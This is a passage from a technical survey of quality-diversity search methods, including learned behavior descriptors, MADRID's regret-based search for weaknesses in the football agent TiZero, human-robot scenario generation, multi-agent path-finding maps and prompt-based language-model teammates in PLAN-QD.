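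Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Elites (CMA-ME) learns such joint changes. The method, introduced in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2019), builds on an established optimizer that draws candidates from a normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(m, C)$. The mean $m$ is the center of the current search, and the covariance matrix $C$ sets how far and in which directions the candidates spread. After each batch, the optimizer moves $m$ toward the most successful candidates and stretches $C$ along the directions in which it found them.

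CMA-ME runs several of these samplers, called emitters, on one shared archive. In the version used in the main test, an emitter ranks candidates by how they improve the archive. Those that filled an empty cell come first, followed by those that replaced an elite, ordered by how much they improved on it. For example, if bargainers that demand more and also concede faster keep entering the archive, later mutations will tend to raise both together. If a whole batch adds nothing, the emitter restarts from a random elite.

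The main test was a search for players of the card game Hearthstone. Each candidate was a small neural network with 104 weights, and all played the same deck against six fixed opponents. The descriptors were the average number of cards in hand and the average length of the game. Each run evaluated 50,000 candidates over 200 games apiece, which took 12 hours on 500 processors. CMA-ME filled 29 percent of the cells, compared with 21 percent for MAP-Elites, and its QD-score was more than twice as high. Its best player won 64 percent of games, while the best from MAP-Elites won 49 percent.

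The choice of emitter affects how much of the archive is filled. On an artificial problem with 100 parameters, MAP-Elites filled 16 percent of cells, two kinds of emitter filled 21 and 28 percent, and a third kind, which optimized only fitness, filled 3 percent. Cully later combined these three with ordinary random mutation and had the algorithm favor whichever had recently added the most candidates to the archive. On six tasks, this mixture was at least as good as the best single method.

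Adaptive mutation needs candidates made of continuous numbers. It would not work directly on the Hanabi rule lists, because there is no halfway point between "play a card" and "discard a card". Like MIQD, it does not affect which partners share a cell.

### New teams from existing members

When each candidate is a whole team, a search can also create new teams by exchanging members between existing ones. *Mix-ME* (Ingvarsson, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2023) adds this operation to MAP-Elites. To form a team of three, the algorithm picks three teams from the archive at random, then takes the first member from the first team, the second from the second and the third from the third. These exchanges produce a third of each batch, and ordinary mutations produce the rest.

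One team may have an excellent first member and another an excellent second member. To produce a team with both, mutation alone would have to improve both positions within a single line of descent.

The researchers tested Mix-ME on five simulated robots, with two to six agents each controlling some of the joints. Each agent observed only part of the robot's state, and all agents shared one reward for moving forward efficiently. The descriptor was the share of time each foot touched the ground. On the three robots with more than two agents, Mix-ME outperformed a version without exchanges in coverage, QD-score and best fitness. On a walker with two agents, it did slightly worse in QD-score and clearly worse in coverage and best fitness. The paper suggests that mixing loses its effectiveness in small teams.

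They also weakened one leg or changed gravity after the search, then looked for the best team in each archive without retraining. Mix-ME again did better with more than two agents and worse on the walker. The archives of teams also held up better than archives of single controllers for the whole robot when a leg was weak, but results were mixed when gravity was altered. The paper points out that the descriptor measures how much a robot uses each leg, so for any given leg, an archive sorted by it should contain gaits that rely little on that leg. There is no similar reason to expect a good gait for stronger gravity.

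These tasks were all fully cooperative, so the results do not extend to bargaining or other games in which one player's gain may be another's loss. The archive also stores complete teams, so an evaluator who uses one member as a test partner knows how well its team performed, but not how it will play with agents from outside that team. Mix-ME did worst with two players, and many of the games used to test partners have only two.

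### AURORA: descriptors from compressed recordings

All of these methods still need a designer to specify what to measure. AURORA instead learns the descriptor from recordings of the candidates' behavior. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) describes how it alternates between searching for new candidates and training an encoder, a program that compresses each recording into a few numbers. After each training phase, AURORA recalculates the descriptors of everything in the archive.

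The encoder is often part of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it. If $r_x$ is the recording of candidate $x$, $E$ the encoder and $D$ the decoder that does the reconstruction, training typically minimizes

$$\sum_x \lVert r_x - D(E(r_x)) \rVert^2,$$

and the compressed code $E(r_x)$ serves as the descriptor. AURORA needs no labels, only recordings of the same form for every candidate.

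*Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) tested AURORA on a maze robot, a six-legged robot and an air-hockey task. AURORA found varied, high-performing collections without hand-made descriptors. But it had raw sensor data, while the methods it was compared with used less informative hand-made measures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery*, a study of simulated robots, reported only a "very small performance loss" when AURORA's learned descriptors replaced the hand-made ones in MAP-Elites.

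A more recent comparison was less favorable to AURORA. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, proposed a different way to learn descriptors, based on how often a candidate takes each action in each state. They define this "occupancy measure" as

$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(S_t=s, A_t=a),$$

where $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. AutoQD converts these frequencies into a long list of numbers, arranged so that candidates with similar frequencies are close together. It then keeps the few directions in which the candidates vary most, with more weight on fitter candidates.

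The researchers ran the same search algorithm with each kind of descriptor on six control tasks, three times per task. They then placed all the results on the hand-made grid and calculated the QD-score there, in units of 10,000.

| Task | Hand-made descriptors | AURORA | AutoQD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 182.6 | 5.6 | 361.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 24.9 | 11.4 | 30.8 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
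| Swimmer | 11.1 | 8.1 | 21.3 |
| Walker2d | 11.4 | 7.7 | 18.4 |
| BipedalWalker | 1.8 | 3.0 | 6.1 |

AutoQD did best on every task, even though the search that used the hand-made descriptors had the advantage of working on the grid used for scoring. Auerbach and colleagues had found something similar in mazes. AURORA did worse than the hand-made descriptors on five of the six tasks, and its score on the ant was far lower. The earlier study of AURORA used different search algorithms, which may explain part of the disagreement.

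On Walker2d, the hand-made descriptors scored better on a second measure of diversity, based on the range of states and actions. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis report that AutoQD seemed to overemphasize the feet and missed gaits that fully lift the legs. This emphasis was an unintended result of how AutoQD summarized the data.

### Human judgments and language models

A designer may be able to recognize different behaviors without knowing how to measure them. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023), or QDHF, learns descriptors from people's judgments of similarity. For example, a judge might watch three partners and decide that $y$ resembles $x$ more than $z$ does. Training can then look for a descriptor that agrees with the judge:

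$$\lVert b(x)-b(y)\rVert < \lVert b(x)-b(z)\rVert.$$

The method needs enough of these judgments to generalize to candidates that no judge has seen. It outperformed existing ways of learning descriptors without human input and compared well with hand-made descriptors. It also made the output of a text-to-image system much more varied. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) tested a related method with MAP-Elites on a standard set of quality-diversity tasks. The resulting descriptors matched human requirements much better than purely data-driven ones.

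*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), or QDAIF, uses a language model to write variations of a text, rate their quality, and rate the features that determine which cell each one belongs in. The designer can therefore describe a feature in ordinary words. The paper tests the method on opinion pieces, short stories and poems. Human raters largely agreed with the model's ratings and found that the method improved both quality and diversity. A language model could similarly read negotiation transcripts and rate how threatening each partner sounds, but agreement with human raters about poems is weak evidence that it would recognize a bluff.

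### Pictures of the game

If a game has a visual display, a pretrained vision model can supply the descriptor without new training. In GAME, Anne and colleagues used CLIP to turn each of ten frames from a contest into 256 numbers, for a descriptor of 2,560 numbers. GAME sorted candidates with an archive that moves its region centers toward unfamiliar behavior, so the designer did not have to guess the limits of the behavior space.

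The picture descriptor was compared with two alternatives in a battle game between two armies of 160 units. One alternative listed the units' positions at four moments, also as 2,560 numbers. The other was hand-made and used the average remaining health and the time until the battle ended. Over three runs each, the picture descriptor led to higher coverage, a higher QD-score and significantly stronger strategies than either alternative.

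The strength result is more convincing than the variety result, although selecting by picture did no better than selecting at random in the tournament study. The researchers measured variety on a two-dimensional summary of visual behavior, which favors a search that used pictures, and the summary captured only about a third of the variation.

Of the 2025 and 2026 comparisons discussed here, the one using this battle game comes closest to a test with game partners. However, the candidates were opponents, and the researchers did not use them to look for weaknesses in a separate agent. The comparisons of AutoQD and Dominated Novelty Search used single robots. It is therefore still unknown whether learned descriptors would produce better teammates or bargaining partners than hand-made ones.

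### Does learning remove the designer's bias?

The argument for learning descriptors from data is that hand-made ones limit a search to differences their designers thought of. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), a study of sound design, notes that manual descriptors require expertise and may miss important relationships, and that classifiers trained on labeled examples can inherit the bias of those examples. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) aims for an entirely unsupervised search that needs no prior knowledge of the task.

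Somebody still decides what goes into the recording. If a negotiation log contains offers but not deliveries, no encoder can distinguish a partner that keeps its word from one that doesn't. Even a complete log contains only what happened. Suppose one partner always delivers, and another delivers until a deal is worth more than 10 points. If no deal in the search exceeds 8 points, their recordings can be identical. Any encoder gives identical recordings the same code:

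$$r_x = r_y \;\Rightarrow\; E(r_x) = E(r_y).$$

The recorded behavior does not show that the second partner would cheat on a large deal. A probe partner that offers a 12-point deal would reveal this, but a larger encoder would not. AutoQD's occupancy measure likewise could not separate "always cooperate", tit-for-tat and grim trigger in self-play, because all three visit the same states and take the same actions.

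The choice of compression objective also affects which behaviors the descriptors capture. Suppose each recording contains 20 offers and one entry for whether the partner delivered. If each offer has a variance of 0.04 across candidates, the offers contribute 0.80 to the total variance. If 5 percent of candidates fail to deliver, that entry contributes only $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$, or less than 6 percent of the total. An encoder that outputs two numbers will probably use both to describe offers, because ignoring delivery adds so little to its error. Partners that break agreements then share regions with partners that keep them and may lose their places in the archive. If they do, the next round of training will include even fewer of them.

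AutoQD has a different blind spot because it gives later steps less weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the last of 20 rounds counts for about one-seventh as much as the first ($0.9^{19} \approx 0.135$), so a betrayal in the last round would barely change the descriptor. Raising $\gamma$ would help, but designers have a reason to do so only if they care about late betrayals.

QDHF and QDAIF replace the choice of descriptor with the choice of a judge and of the question the judge answers. People who watch short clips may group partners by tone of voice or speed and overlook how they respond to being cheated. A language model may rate a polite liar as cooperative, especially if the transcript leaves out the facts that would expose the lie. Vision models have a similar limit, since two armies can form the same pattern on screen for different reasons.

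Learned descriptors also make an archive harder to interpret. On a hand-made grid, a cell might contain partners that demand 0.50 to 0.75 of the pie and keep fewer than half of their agreements. A learned cell might be the region around (0.3, −1.2) in a space whose two dimensions have no labels. In AURORA, the meaning of those dimensions can change each time the encoder retrains, and a second run may arrange the same behaviors differently. To compare agents on such an archive, evaluators need to freeze the final encoder and store it with the partners.

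Even so, learned descriptors can expose variation that nobody thought to name. On the HalfCheetah task, AutoQD found many ways to slide forward with subtle joint movements. They were slow, so they would make poor elites if speed were the aim, but Hedayatian and Nikolaidis found them without specifying sliding in advance. An evaluator could use a learned search to find new descriptors by watching games with elites from distant parts of the archive and looking for what separates them. For example, the partners at one end might all raise their demands whenever the other side makes a concession. The designer may never have thought of this habit, but could then count how often each partner does it and use that count as a hand-designed descriptor in the next search.

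## Searching for situations in which a given agent fails

The archives so far have mostly held partners. When an evaluator searches for one agent's failures, the candidates are often starting positions, room layouts or maps, sometimes combined with the behavior of a simulated person. The descriptors determine which failures compete for the same cell.

### Why a bad result is not enough

An agent may score low only because no agent could have done much better, as with the bargaining partner that demands 0.90 and never concedes. Using regret as fitness avoids this problem.

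In four invented football situations, a team gets 1 point if it scores the next goal, −1 if it concedes it, and 0 if nobody scores.

| Situation | Tested agent | Best possible play | Reference player | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent has the ball at an empty goal | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent kicks the ball into its own goal | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent misses an easy chance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
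| Agent misses a difficult chance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A search for low scores would rank the hopeless position as high as the own goal, and above both missed chances. True regret is zero for the hopeless position and 1 for the own goal and each missed chance. Estimated regret compares the agent with a reference player, because the best possible play is unknown. The estimate is zero for the difficult chance because the reference player misses it too.

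### How MADRID searches for weaknesses

Samvelyan and colleagues tested their method, MADRID, on TiZero, an agent that had learned to play eleven-a-side simulated football during 45 days of training on a large computing system. TiZero controls a team's ten outfield players, while the game's software controls the goalkeepers. Each candidate in the search is a starting position described by 42 numbers, two coordinates each for the 20 outfield players and the ball.

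Let $V^\theta(A,B)$ be the average result of team $A$ against team $B$ from starting position $\theta$, with goals counted as in the table. The estimated regret is

$$\widetilde{\text{Regret}}(\theta) = V^\theta(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V^\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T),$$

where $\pi_T$ is TiZero and $\pi_R$ is a reference policy (a policy is the rule or network that chooses an agent's actions). In the first term, the reference policy takes over one of the teams and plays against TiZero. In the second, TiZero plays both teams from the same position. The opponent is TiZero either way, so the difference measures how much better the reference policy did in TiZero's place.

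Regret can range from −2 to 2. A regret of 1 can mean that the reference policy scores where TiZero does not, or that it prevents a goal that TiZero concedes.

The 51 reference policies are 48 versions of TiZero, saved at different stages of its training, and three bots that come with the game. The archive divides the field into 160 cells by ball position and has a separate layer of these cells for each reference policy, for a total of 8,160 cells. A starting position competes only with others that have the ball in the same part of the field and use the same reference policy.

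The search begins by putting random starting positions into every layer. It then picks a stored position and its reference policy, and shifts the players and the ball by random amounts. The experiments used CMA-ME, which adapted the size and direction of these shifts during the search. TiZero and the reference policy play from the new position until the first goal or for at most 128 time steps, compared with 3,000 in a full game. Because the same position can lead to different results, the method averages the regret over four repetitions. It then uses the usual MAP-Elites rule to decide whether the new position enters the archive.

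In the football experiments, Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search three times for each reference policy. A run of 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days on one GPU and ten CPUs.

### What MADRID found

In about 90 percent of the situations MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. Reference policies scored against TiZero in about 70 percent of cases, and in most of the others neither side scored. The search had selected these situations for high regret, so the figures do not show that TiZero usually loses to weaker players.

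Comparing MADRID with two simpler baselines helps explain its result. The random baseline generates new starting positions and keeps no archive. Its average regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero plays better than the reference policies from random positions. The targeted baseline also generates each position from scratch, but keeps those with the highest regret in an archive. It did almost as well as MADRID at first, then fell behind. Keeping the highest-regret random positions was therefore enough for early progress, but further progress depended on mutating them.

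The archive contained high-regret situations all over the field. Regret tended to be highest when the team the reference policy took over had the ball near the opponent's goal. Later versions of TiZero revealed more severe weaknesses than earlier ones, and the three bots were about as useful as versions from the middle of training.

Samvelyan and colleagues describe eleven weaknesses:

| What TiZero does | What the reference policy does |
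|---|---|
| Passes to a teammate who is clearly offside | Runs toward the goal with the ball |
| Shoots into its own goal | Counterattacks |
| Fails to stop an opponent who moves slowly with the ball | Walks past the defenders and scores |
| Shoots from a narrow angle | Moves to a better position first |
| Keeps the ball when a teammate is better placed | Passes |
| Shoots while sprinting | Stops sprinting before it shoots |
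| Runs back and forth with the ball | Attacks the goal |
| Gives an attacker space to shoot | Closes in on the attacker |
| Runs back with the whole team, leaving one attacker alone | Moves the attacker into a better position |
| Hesitates in front of the goal | Shoots immediately |
| Ignores a ball it could reach before the goalkeeper | Gets to the ball and scores |

The researchers found these weaknesses by watching the highest-ranked situations from the archive. Ball position had spread the search across the field but did not separate the failures by type. An offside pass and an own goal can start with the ball in the same cell, and for a given reference policy the archive keeps only the situation with the higher regret.

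One habit can also cause failures in many cells. TiZero's players sprint all the time, which may explain both their trouble with slow opponents and some of their missed shots. Many filled cells therefore do not imply many separate weaknesses, and even the list of eleven may include several effects of the same cause. The paper gives no count for each weakness, but it describes hesitation before a shot as the most common one revealed by the bots.

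The recordings also showed mistakes that the regret formula does not measure directly. The formula compares how the reference policy and TiZero perform when controlling the same team. In the example with the slow opponent, the reference policy controls the attacker, and TiZero controls the defenders who fail to stop it, as it does in both games. An evaluator who looked only at the regret value could conclude that TiZero attacks badly from that position and miss that it also defends badly.

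To study offside passes further, an evaluator could run a second search with the number of offside passes as an added descriptor. This search could show whether they happen only near the opponent's goal or in other attacks too.

### What a weak reference policy misses

As the difficult chance showed, an estimate close to zero can mean that TiZero played well or that the reference policy made an equally costly mistake. (With only a few repetitions, luck can also make an estimate too high.)

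A reference policy only needs to outperform the tested agent in some situations, not overall. Samvelyan and colleagues use a collection of reference policies because different policies may be good at different things. For example, the built-in bots consistently pass to well-placed teammates, which was enough to reveal TiZero's reluctance to do so.

But 48 of the 51 reference policies are earlier versions of TiZero, so they may share many of its limitations. If neither TiZero nor any earlier version learned to switch the ball to the far side of the field, and the three bots can't do it either, then a situation in which this pass would certainly lead to a goal could have an estimated regret of zero in all 51 layers. Saving more versions from the same training run would probably not help, but adding a separately trained agent might, even if it were a worse player overall.

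### Robots that work with people

In human-robot interaction, a test situation needs a simulated person as well as an environment. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, tested a robotic arm that a user steers with a joystick toward one of several bottles. The robot infers from the joystick movements which bottle the user wants and helps by moving toward the likely target.

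Each candidate consists of the positions of the bottles and five sideways deviations from the simulated user's straight path. Fitness is the time the arm needs to reach the correct bottle, up to a limit of 10 seconds. The two descriptors are the distance from the user's target to the nearest other bottle and how far the user strays from the straight path. One version replaces the second descriptor with how rational the user's inputs appear.

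This search uses no reference player. Fontaine and Nikolaidis point out that the single worst scenario would be of little interest, because it might just have a user who keeps pushing the joystick the wrong way. Their archive uses its descriptors to keep scenarios with users who stray far in separate cells, so they cannot displace failures that happen with a nearly perfect user. Those failures are more informative because the evaluator can hardly blame the user for them.

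With two bottles and the user's deviation as a descriptor, MAP-Elites filled 63 percent of the cells after 10,000 scenarios. Random sampling filled 48 percent, and an optimizer that searched only for long completion times filled 39 percent. With apparent rationality as the descriptor, MAP-Elites again filled 63 percent, while random sampling filled 22 percent and the optimizer filled 25 percent. Almost any random deviation makes a user look much less rational, so random sampling rarely produced highly rational users.

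Many failures were predictable, such as those with a very erratic user and two bottles close together. One surprising failure occurred when one bottle stood right behind the other and the user wanted the one at the back. The robot stopped at the front bottle, even though the user steered almost perfectly.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis discovered this by replaying elites, then looked for the cause in the robot's program. The program assigned a lower cost to a bottle once the arm came close to it, so the robot overestimated the probability that the nearer bottle was the target. The simulated user also pushed the joystick only gently near the end of each stretch of the path, and the robot's movement canceled out these inputs. Removing the cost reduction solved the problem in the examples they checked. A user could also free the arm by pushing the joystick as hard as possible, but would have to push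 against the robot's movement.

Neither descriptor records whether the bottles stand in a line. Two bottles side by side and two in a line can be equally far apart, so with the same user they fall into the same cell. The archive keeps the slower case, so an evaluator who reads only the grid might think the robot fails whenever the bottles are that far apart. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest adding alignment as a descriptor in a follow-up search. More generally, they recommend starting with a few descriptors, studying the failures, and choosing new descriptors based on them.

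In *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021) searched for kitchen layouts in the cooking game Overcooked. A neural network trained on human-designed kitchens proposed each layout, and a repair program changed it as little as possible so that the players could complete the task. The descriptors were the differences between the robot and the simulated human in how many ingredients and plates each handled and how many orders each delivered.

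To find failures, Fontaine and colleagues needed a fitness measure that would not simply favor kitchens with everything far apart. The tested robot has to infer what the human is about to do, so they compared it with a robot that already knows. They paired each robot with the same simulated human in the same kitchen and used the gap in team performance as fitness. A long walk from the onions to the pot slows down both teams, so it adds little to the gap.

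This works much like regret, but the comparison is biased toward overstating failures, whereas MADRID may understate a mistake if its reference policies are too weak. The informed robot has knowledge that the tested robot cannot have. Even an ideal robot might lose some time working out what the human wants, and the gap would include that time as if it were a failure.

Two of the kitchens show why the failures need inspection. In one, the simulated human picks up an onion just as the robot fills the last free pot. The human walks to the pot anyway and waits there, blocking the robot. The team fails at least partly because the human model's designers had not planned for this case. In the other kitchen, the two get stuck in a narrow corridor. The game frees stuck players with random moves, and the robot wrongly infers from one of these moves that the human wants another onion. It then does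 not back out of the way.

These random moves also make the descriptors vary between games, so the researchers ran each kitchen 50 times and used the median. An average could have been misleading, because a robot that does all the work in half the games and none in the other half would appear to share the work evenly.

They also found that a kitchen's cell in the archive can describe it poorly when the simulated human behaves differently. In the archive of failures, they compared each kitchen's original descriptor values with new measurements. For the difference in orders delivered, the rank correlation was 0.76 with the original human model, 0.50 when the simulated human acted at random 10 percent of the time, and 0.11 when it did so 50 percent of the time.

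Twenty-seven people then played with the robot in 12 of the generated kitchens. The kitchens that had led to an uneven division of work in simulation also did so with people for ingredients and orders, but not significantly for plates. People and the robot were also active at the same time more often in the kitchens where the simulation had predicted this. The time spent stuck did not differ significantly between kitchens, because people quickly stepped aside for the robot. Failures that depend on a simulated human who never gives way may therefore be a poor guide to how the robot would do with real people.

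If the simulator is slow, a search may also run out of time before it finds some kinds of failure. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) uses a neural network to predict how a scenario will turn out. The method searches for scenarios using these predictions, runs the most promising ones in the full simulator, and retrains the network on the actual results. Only scenarios run in the full simulator enter the final archive.

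They used this method on the joystick task and on a longer task in which a person labels packages while a robot stamps them. Fitness was again completion time. For the joystick task, they kept the distance between objects and the user's deviation as descriptors. For the package task, they tried two pairs of descriptors. The first paired the distance between packages with the robot's highest confidence in a wrong guess about the person's target. The second paired the length of the robot's path with the time spent waiting.

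Only about 2 to 4 percent of the network's predictions put a scenario in exactly the right cell, but they were good enough to guide the search. After 10,000 full simulations, both versions of the method had a higher QD-score than MAP-Elites on the joystick task and on the package task with the first pair of descriptors. With the second pair, there was no significant difference. Computing the predictions also takes time, so the method saved time overall only on the package task, where a simulation lasts a couple of minutes.

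On the joystick task, the new method found failures when the user was nearly perfect and the objects were far apart. MAP-Elites found none there, and in the 2020 study the robot had appeared to work efficiently under these conditions. An evaluator with only the earlier archive would probably have considered this region safe, even though a filled cell with low fitness shows only that the search found nothing worse.

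One descriptor for the package task measured how confident the robot became in a wrong guess about the person's target. This is much closer to a possible cause of failure than ball position is in football. If the robot was never very confident in a wrong guess but the task still took a long time, something else had probably gone wrong. Bhatt and colleagues replayed one such case. The robot had inferred the target correctly, but its straight path between two work areas brought the arm close to hitting itself or reaching its joint limits, so it had to stop and plan a new path. The researchers could use the descriptor to rule out the most obvious explanation, but they still had to watch the scenario to find the actual one.

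Some failures occurred only because the file describing the robot contained small errors, which kept the simulated arm from reaching certain objects that the real arm could reach. The search kept finding such failures until the researchers corrected the file. They later recreated four other failures with a real arm and a person who copied the simulated movements. This showed that those failures can happen outside the simulator, but not how often they would happen with people who move freely.

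### Maps for path-finding programs

The same approach works when the tested system controls all the agents. *QD-MAPPER* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; published at AAMAS 2026) examines programs that plan collision-free routes for many agents at once, such as robots in a warehouse. Researchers usually compare these programs on a standard set of 33 human-designed maps. A program can do well on that set and still have trouble with layouts that are rare in it.

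Each candidate is a map of 32 by 32 squares. One descriptor is the number of obstacles, which ranges from 30 to 70 percent of the squares. The other measures how much the small-scale patterns of obstacles differ from those in standard maze maps. For four of the six programs, fitness is computing time, up to 20 seconds. The other two are fast but tend to leave agents blocking one another, so their fitness is higher when fewer agents reach their goals. Each search evaluated 10,000 maps, with five sets of starting points and goals per map.

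One program, LaCAM3, had reportedly solved 99 percent of the standard benchmark, but the search found maps with long corridors and narrow entrances on which the program ran out of time. Another program, PBS, decides which agents have priority over others and plans their routes accordingly. On some maps it stopped without finding a solution, a kind of failure not seen on the standard maps.

A long computing time may reflect a weakness of one program or a map that is hard for every program. Qian and colleagues therefore ran a second kind of search, in which fitness is the difference in performance between two programs. One search compared PBS with EECBS, which resolves collisions one by one and guarantees that its routes are within a set margin of the best. Most maps with more than 512 obstacles were too hard for both, so the difference was small. The researchers then tested selected maps with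 200 sets of starting points and goals. The table shows how often each program found a solution in time.

| Map | EECBS | PBS |
|---|---|---|
| Long, wide corridors | 95.5% | 69.5% |
| Long, narrow corridors open at both ends | 14.5% | 43.0% |
| Irregular obstacles with many dead ends | 100.0% | 77.5% |

An earlier comparison had found EECBS better on five of six benchmark maps. On most of the generated maps, the two performed similarly, and each did better on certain layouts. Likewise, LTF, a program that learned part of its strategy, had done better than the rule-based PIBT on human-designed warehouse maps, but the generated maps gave mixed results. On one with many dead ends, 70 percent of agents reached their goals with PIBT and 56 percent with LTF. On another, the figures were 52 percent with PIBT and 80 percent with LTF.

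The fitness in these comparisons is the absolute difference, so it doesn't show which program did better. Suppose two maps belong in the same cell, and EECBS is 10 seconds faster on one while PBS is 8 seconds faster on the other. The archive keeps only the first map, so it doesn't show that PBS can win with that number and pattern of obstacles. Searching separately for maps that favor EECBS and maps that favor PBS would preserve both.

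## Language-model partners found by searching over prompts

A language model can also act as a test partner. It reads a description of the game and replies with a move, and often a message to the other player. Training a separate model for each partner would be expensive, so researchers use one model for all of them and vary its prompt, the written instructions it receives. A quality-diversity search then treats each prompt as a candidate.

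### The loop with a prompt as the candidate

Random mutation suits the Hanabi rule lists because any rule can go in any position, but random changes to the words of a prompt would mostly produce nonsense. A second language model therefore acts as the mutation operator. The algorithm picks a filled cell, gives the prompt stored there to this model and asks for a change in behavior, such as breaking more agreements. The partner then plays several games with the new prompt, and the search measures the partner's descriptors and fitness in those games and updates the archive as usual.

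For example, suppose a prompt describes a patient trader who wants a fair deal, and the partner given this prompt keeps 95 percent of its agreements. The search then asks the rewriting model for a partner that breaks more agreements, and the model describes a ruthless trader who feels bound by nothing. If the new partner still keeps 90 percent of its agreements, it belongs in the cell for 90 percent, however ruthless its prompt sounds. An evaluator who wrote 20 prompts by hand and labeled each by the character it describes would mislabel this partner, because a model does not always act as its prompt describes.

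Unlike the standard loop, this algorithm can directly prompt the rewriting model for a partner that breaks agreements. Running the games is the only way to check whether the resulting partner does so.

A partner's behavior also depends on which model runs the prompt. The same prompt may produce a ruthless trader with one model and a polite one with its successor. An evaluator therefore has to store the model version and settings with each prompt, and remeasure the whole archive after switching models.

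### PLAN-QD: teams in a simulated kitchen

Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Prompt Generation for Diverse Human-like Teaming and Communication*, used this loop to generate teams for Steakhouse, a cooking game modeled on Overcooked. They call their method PLAN-QD. Two players have 500 time steps to prepare and deliver steaks, some with onions. A dish earns 100 points if delivered in the order requested and 20 if not. Meat has to stay on the grill for 60 time steps, a plate needs three rinses and an onion needs two chops, so teams benefit from dividing the work.

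In the open kitchen, both players can reach everything. In the "forced coordination" kitchen, a barrier separates them, so they have to pass items across counters. The other two kitchens, the ring and the hallway, lie between these extremes.

Each candidate is a pair of prompts that describe the personalities of the two players, Alice and Bob. When a player has to act, the model receives that player's personality, the rules, the state of the kitchen and a short history of actions and messages. It chooses an action from a list, such as picking up a dirty plate, and a planning program works out the individual steps. In half of the experiments, the players can also send each other messages.

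The search starts with the same prompt for both players, describing someone who focuses on the goal and talks or listens to others only when absolutely necessary. The algorithm then picks a random direction in descriptor space and puts it into words, for example that Alice should put more meat on the grill. It asks the rewriting model for a personality that does this while still playing as well as possible.

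The three descriptors measure the difference between Alice and Bob in how much meat they put on the grill, how many onions they chop and how many dishes they serve. If Alice grills six pieces of meat and Bob grills two, the first descriptor is 4. Fitness is the team's total score.

Each search evaluated only 100 pairs of prompts, compared with up to a million candidates in a Hanabi run. Each pair played four episodes, and each episode needed 150 to 250 sequential model queries, so a search took roughly 60,000 to 100,000 queries. Srikanth and colleagues ran all their searches in parallel on eight GPUs, which took six to nine days.

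For each pair, the archive records the median fitness and the median of each descriptor over the four episodes. This prevents one odd game from determining the pair's cell, but it hides rare behavior. If a bargainer keeps all its agreements in three games and none in the fourth, its median rate of kept agreements is 100 percent, the same as for a bargainer that never cheats. An evaluator who cares about occasional betrayal should store the four results separately or use the worst one as a descriptor.

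### Coverage compared with random rewriting

Srikanth and colleagues compared PLAN-QD with a simpler method they call Random Mutation, in which the rewriting model generates 100 pairs of random personalities based on the same initial prompt. This method does not specify which behaviors should vary, and does not build on prompts that worked. In both methods, Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, wrote the prompts and played the game.

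The researchers measured coverage on the three descriptors and on nine other measures that the search had not used. With so few candidates, a grid of all 12 measures would be almost empty, so they calculated coverage for two measures at a time and averaged the results. The three descriptors make three pairs. The paper reports 66 pairs for the nine other measures, but nine measures make only $9 \times 8 / 2 = 36$ pairs, and 66 is the number for all 12 measures together.

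| Kitchen | Messages | Descriptors: PLAN-QD | Descriptors: random | Other measures: PLAN-QD | Other measures: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | No | 35.3% | 29.8% | 32.8% | 24.1% |
| Open | Yes | 34.2% | 24.8% | 31.6% | 20.6% |
| Ring | No | 29.8% | 24.0% | 32.7% | 24.0% |
| Ring | Yes | 27.3% | 22.0% | 32.6% | 25.3% |
| Hallway | No | 38.3% | 24.5% | 31.9% | 19.1% |
| Hallway | Yes | 32.5% | 27.8% | 30.1% | 20.4% |
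| Forced coordination | No | 13.2% | 5.8% | 10.4% | 4.5% |
| Forced coordination | Yes | 8.8% | 5.2% | 7.0% | 4.0% |

PLAN-QD did better in every row. Its average QD-score was also higher each time, so the extra cells did not just contain teams that scored nothing. The number of parallel episodes in the paper implies that the researchers ran each method only once per row, so the size of the advantage in any one kitchen is uncertain. But if the two methods were equally good, PLAN-QD would have only about a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight comparisons on the descriptors.

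The comparison doesn't show why PLAN-QD did better, because it both gave the rewriting model directions for what to vary and built on earlier prompts. A third method could give the model the same directions but always start from the initial prompt. If that did just as well, an evaluator could request prompts for each direction instead of searching in many small steps.

Coverage in forced coordination was probably low partly because many cells are impossible to fill. For example, when only Alice can reach the grill, Bob cannot put more meat on it than she does.

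The higher coverage on the nine other measures is encouraging, but several of those measures are closely related to the descriptors. A player has to pick up meat before grilling it and put an onion on the board before chopping it. A search that varies who grills will almost automatically vary who picks up the meat. The result provides little evidence about variation in unrelated traits, such as how a player reacts when a teammate fails to help.

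Srikanth and colleagues also report that PLAN-QD found some behavior absent from their recordings of human teams. In the open kitchen, for example, it produced teams in which the second player picked up far more meat than the first. This behavior may not be new, because human teams showed the reverse, and which player counts as "first" is arbitrary in a kitchen where both can reach everything.

### Comparison with human teams

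The recordings came from an experiment with 54 people, who played all four kitchens in pairs. Some pairs could talk over Zoom and the others could not communicate. The analysis covered 48 participants, 24 in each group.

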